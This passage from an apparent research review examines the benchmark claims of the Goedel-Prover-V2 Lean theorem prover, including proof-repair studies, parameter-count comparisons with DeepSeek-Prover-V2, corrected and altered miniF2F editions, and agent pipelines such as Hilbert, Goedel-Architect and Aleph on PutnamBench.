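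V2 is also worse at repairing proofs than its benchmark scores might suggest. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, broke correct proofs and gave models one try at fixing each. Of 1,835 broken proofs, V2's 32B model fixed 26.8% and its 8B model 15.5%. The test used a much newer version of Lean than V2's developers did, which may have lowered its scores. After further training on similar broken proofs, the 8B model fixed 34.6%, but almost all the improvement was on proofs with a swapped tactic or theorem name. On proofs where a language model had rewritten one line, its success rate fell from 20.0% to 18.5%.

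*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of prover, and it measured running time directly. The study added repair to a search program that builds proofs one step at a time. With five candidate steps at each point and one repair for each failed step, the program took 192 seconds per theorem and proved 33.5%. With eight candidates and no repairs, it took 201 seconds and proved 34.8%. Repair was clearly worth the extra time only when the program could try a single candidate, where it raised the share proved from 7.1% to 9.0% and added less than a second. The first repair also brought 84% to 96% of the total gain, so V2's second round may add rather little, even though it is the part of the attempt that takes the most computation.

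Lin and colleagues also tried repairing only the part of a proof that Lean had rejected, rather than rewriting the whole proof. They used `extract_goal` to isolate that part, had the prover solve it as a separate problem, and put the solution back into the original proof. This raised miniF2F scores by one to two points at the same budget.

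## Do small open provers match far larger systems?

Lin and colleagues say that the smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. They also conclude that open teams can advance formal proving without extremely large models.

### Scores with equal numbers of attempts

| Test and attempts per problem | V2-8B | V2-32B | DeepSeek-7B | DeepSeek-671B | Kimina-70B |
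|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 32 | 84.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| miniF2F, 1024 | 87.9% | 91.8% | – | – | 87.7% |
| miniF2F, 8192 | 90.2% | 92.2% | 82.0% | 88.9% | – |
| PutnamBench, 32 | – | 43 problems | – | 22 problems | – |

Goedel-Prover-V2-8B leads DeepSeek's large model by about five problems at 32 attempts per problem and about three at 8192. The test conditions were nearly the same. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that they used the Kimina edition of miniF2F, as Goedel-Prover-V2's developers did, but corrected one more test problem. Both teams used Lean 4.9.

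Both scores at 32 attempts have a resampling margin of ±0.6 points, so luck in the attempts probably doesn't explain V2-8B's lead. But the lead could be due to which problems happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose V2-8B solves ten problems that DeepSeek's model misses, and misses five that DeepSeek's model solves. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those fifteen problems, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 30% of the time. It is therefore safer to say that V2-8B matches DeepSeek's model than that it outperforms it.

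V2-32B has a firmer lead over DeepSeek's model, solving 14 more problems on miniF2F and nearly twice as many on PutnamBench. It solves 43 PutnamBench problems, close to the 47 that Lin's team lists for DeepSeek's model with 1024 attempts (Ren's team reports 49). But the PutnamBench comparison leaves out V2-8B, so the claim about an 80-fold difference in size rests on miniF2F, the easier benchmark.

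### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3, which has a mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain many sub-networks, and a router selects a few for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Goedel-Prover-V2's models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

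The compute needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. By that measure, DeepSeek's model uses 4.6 times as much compute per token as V2-8B, but only 1.2 times as much as V2-32B. Total compute also depends on answer length, so V2-8B would lose its whole compute advantage if its answers were 4.6 times as long as DeepSeek's. Giving each model 32 attempts doesn't control for answer length.

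The 80-fold difference applies to memory, because a machine has to load all the parameters even if most are idle at any moment. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's model takes 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. At two bytes per parameter, V2-32B takes 64 gigabytes and V2-8B takes 16, so either fits on one such GPU. For a research group with a single server, memory may determine which model it can run.

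Kimina-Prover-70B makes a cleaner comparison because it is dense too. V2-8B is ahead of it by one or two problems at 32 attempts and by less than one at 1024. That is a tie with a model almost nine times as large, in both memory and compute per token, and it's probably the best evidence for the claim about small models. (Kimina's model also reached 92.2% with test-time reinforcement learning, but Lin's team lists the budget for that as unknown.)

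### Learning from a larger model

Some of the first proofs and repairs used to train Goedel-Prover-V2 came from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. The broader conclusion therefore applies to running V2 but not to training it.

Copying alone can't explain V2's scores, though, since V2 does better than its teacher. One reason may be that Lean filters the training data. A model trained only on accepted proofs learns from its teacher's successes and none of its failures, so it might need far fewer attempts to do what the teacher can do occasionally. V2-32B scores 88.1% with 32 attempts, close to the 88.9% that DeepSeek's model scores with 8192. But V2-32B also solves eight more problems than DeepSeek's model when both have 8192 attempts.

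DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model is a useful comparison because it had the same teacher as V2-8B. Ren and colleagues trained it on outputs that the 671-billion-parameter model had produced during reinforcement learning, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. It scores nine points below V2-8B at 32 attempts, so something besides the teacher must account for the gap. The starting model is an obvious candidate. DeepSeek's small prover started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, the same older model that the first Goedel-Prover started from, while V2 started from Qwen3, which could already reason at length. Lin's team reports no version of V2 trained without DeepSeek's proofs, so the teacher's exact contribution is unknown.

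DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training problems, in turn, came partly from open datasets, including the first Goedel-Prover's. Leang and colleagues have since used Goedel-Prover-V2-32B to write proofs for training Pythagoras-Prover. The 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover scores 86.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, above both Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. The largest model that Leang's team used directly to build the training data had 235 billion parameters and wrote simplified practice problems.

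### Corrected and altered problems

All these comparisons depend on the benchmark statements being sound. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 statements and released two new editions. The simpler edition includes the answer in the statement, as miniF2F usually does. The competition edition restores the original form of the IMO and AMC problems, so the prover may have to find the answer or choose it from several options.

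| Prover, 32 attempts | Original test | Corrected, simpler edition | Corrected, competition edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |

V2 stays on top in every edition, but Ospanov's team didn't test DeepSeek's 671-billion model, so the table can't settle the 80-fold claim.

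The 1981 IMO problem that Lin and colleagues discuss shows how much easier a statement can become. It defines a function on non-negative integers by three rules:

- f(0, y) = y + 1
- f(x + 1, 0) = f(x, 1)
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

Working upward from the first rule gives f(1, y) = y + 2, then f(2, y) = 2y + 3, then f(3, y) = 2^(y+3) − 3. Setting x = 3 in the last rule gives f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y)+3) − 3, which is all a prover has to show in miniF2F. A contestant also has to use f(4, 0) = 13 to show that f(4, 1981) is a tower of 1984 twos, minus 3.

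Ospanov's team attributes the lower scores to restoring this kind of difficulty. That explanation fits the results of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 13 fewer problems on the simpler corrected edition. It lost 17 of the 85 problems whose original versions were too easy and gained five that had been unprovable, a net loss of 12. V2 solved 19 fewer problems, but these two groups account for a net loss of only two (ten lost and eight gained). Unless the groups overlap, the remaining net loss of 17 came from problems whose difficulty had supposedly not changed much. V2 may have come to depend somewhat on the exact form of the original statements, though a difference in set-up could also explain the loss.

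Another test started from the problems in English. Kimina's formalizer had up to 128 tries to translate each one, and V2 then had 32 attempts at a proof. It succeeded on 77.5% of the original test problems. When the researchers gave no credit for proving a statement much easier than the contest problem, the score dropped by 69 problems, to 49.2%.

Lean experts judged 90.6% of the translations accurate, so mistranslation can explain only about 23 of the 69. Most of the rest presumably come from miniF2F's English texts, some of which are easier than the contest problems. With corrected texts, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%. The 49.2% is therefore due more to the benchmark than to the prover. The score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model fell similarly, from 69.7% to 40.2%.

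Leang and colleagues tested for memorization more directly with MiniF2F-ALF, a set of 488 altered miniF2F test problems. A language model wrote five variants of each original, for example by generalizing it or changing its numbers, and the team kept the two least similar to the rest. V2-32B scored 83.6% with 32 attempts, 4.5 points below its score on the original problems. A model that had mostly memorized proofs would probably have lost far more. Some of the drop may also come from false variants, since the team checked that the variants were well-formed, which doesn't guarantee that they are true.

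Leang's team trained its own models on similar alterations and expected their scores to drop less. As expected, the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover lost only 2.9 points. But the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, a slightly larger drop than V2-32B's, so the benefit of that training isn't clear.

### Systems that plan and revise

Later small models have improved on V2 only modestly. With 2048 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover-32B solves 93.0% of miniF2F and 93 PutnamBench problems, where V2's best is 86. Doubling Pythagoras-Prover-32B's attempts from 1024 to 2048 added five problems.

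Much larger gains came from agent pipelines, which call language models many times to plan a proof, prove its parts and respond to Lean's errors.

| System | Models it uses | PutnamBench problems solved | Cost or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | V2-32B | 86 of 644 | 184 self-corrected attempts |
| Pythagoras-Prover | Its own 32B model | 93 of 672 | 2048 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | ByteDance's closed model | 331 of 657 | Undisclosed |
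| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro and V2-32B | 462 of 660 | Over $160,000 (a rival team's estimate) |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 508 of 672 | $294 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | 597 of 672 | $986 |
| Aleph | Undisclosed | 672 of 672 | $49,714 |

V2 is part of one of these systems, *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), which pairs a general-purpose model that plans with a specialized prover. The prover first makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If they fail, the planner writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. The prover makes four attempts at each gap, the planner tries the ones that remain, and the system splits any it can't fill into smaller pieces.

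Varambally's team swapped both parts, which makes it possible to see how much each contributes on miniF2F:

| Planner | V2-32B as prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as prover (no written reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None, four attempts | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |

V2 is 13 points ahead of the small DeepSeek prover without a planner, but with a Gemini planner the two are within five problems of each other, and V2 isn't always ahead. The gain from adding a planner is even larger on PutnamBench, where V2 solved 86 problems by itself and Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, solved 462. But Gemini does poorly when it writes whole Lean proofs by itself, solving only 49.1% of miniF2F in 16,384 attempts.

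*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) similarly combines V2 with a planner. V2 is the default prover, its companion formalizer translates English problems into formal statements, and OpenAI's GPT-5 outlines the proofs that V2 can't find directly. Without these outlines, the system scores 90.4% on miniF2F, the same as V2-32B with self-correction.

Several of V2's developers have since built a pipeline that doesn't use V2. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open general-purpose model, for every role. The model first writes a blueprint, a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas that lead to the theorem. Each lemma lists the others that its proof may use. Separate runs of the model then try to prove the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a search tool for Mathlib. When a run fails, the model reports what went wrong or proves that the lemma is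 false. It then revises the blueprint, keeping the lemmas it has already proved, and the cycle repeats up to 16 times.

A 1971 Putnam problem illustrates the loop by asking for a proof that if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. The first blueprint included a lemma that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function. The prover refuted it with the function that is always zero, and the next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. Across PutnamBench, the first blueprints solved 200 problems, and revisions brought the total to 508. Starting from an informal proof and allowing up to four tries per problem raised the total to 597.

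DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't an especially strong prover without this tooling. Writing whole proofs with 32 attempts, it solved 67.6% of miniF2F and 6.5% of a random sample of 200 PutnamBench problems. On the full benchmarks, V2-32B scores 88.1% on miniF2F and 6.7% on PutnamBench. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could call Lean and search Mathlib as it worked, its score on the PutnamBench sample rose to 54.5%, and the blueprint pipeline reached 76.0%.

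The pipeline also doesn't win simply by using more compute. V2 generates almost 12 million tokens over 184 self-corrected attempts at a problem it never solves, based on averages that Leang's team measured. Chung and colleagues report that Goedel-Architect solved half of the 200-problem sample within about 7 million tokens per problem, including the text it read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs far more memory than V2-32B but less compute per token, because it has 284 billion parameters and activates only 13 billion of them for each token.

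It is also a newer model, and it may have seen old Putnam problems and solutions in training. So Chung's team tested Goedel-Architect on the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model in the pipeline. It solved three, each time starting from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result isn't directly comparable with the PutnamBench score, because the olympiad is a different and very hard exam.

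Aleph's perfect score cost about 50 times as much as Goedel-Architect's score of 597. Logical Intelligence, which hasn't released Aleph publicly, started with a limit of $100 per problem and raised it for the problems that remained unsolved. The average proof used about 18 lemmas and 2,538 calls to Lean. Aleph also had the English problems to compare with the formal ones, and it found errors in 28 formal statements, which PutnamBench's maintainers then corrected. Earlier systems that ran on the uncorrected versions may have missed some of those problems because the formal statements were impossible to prove.
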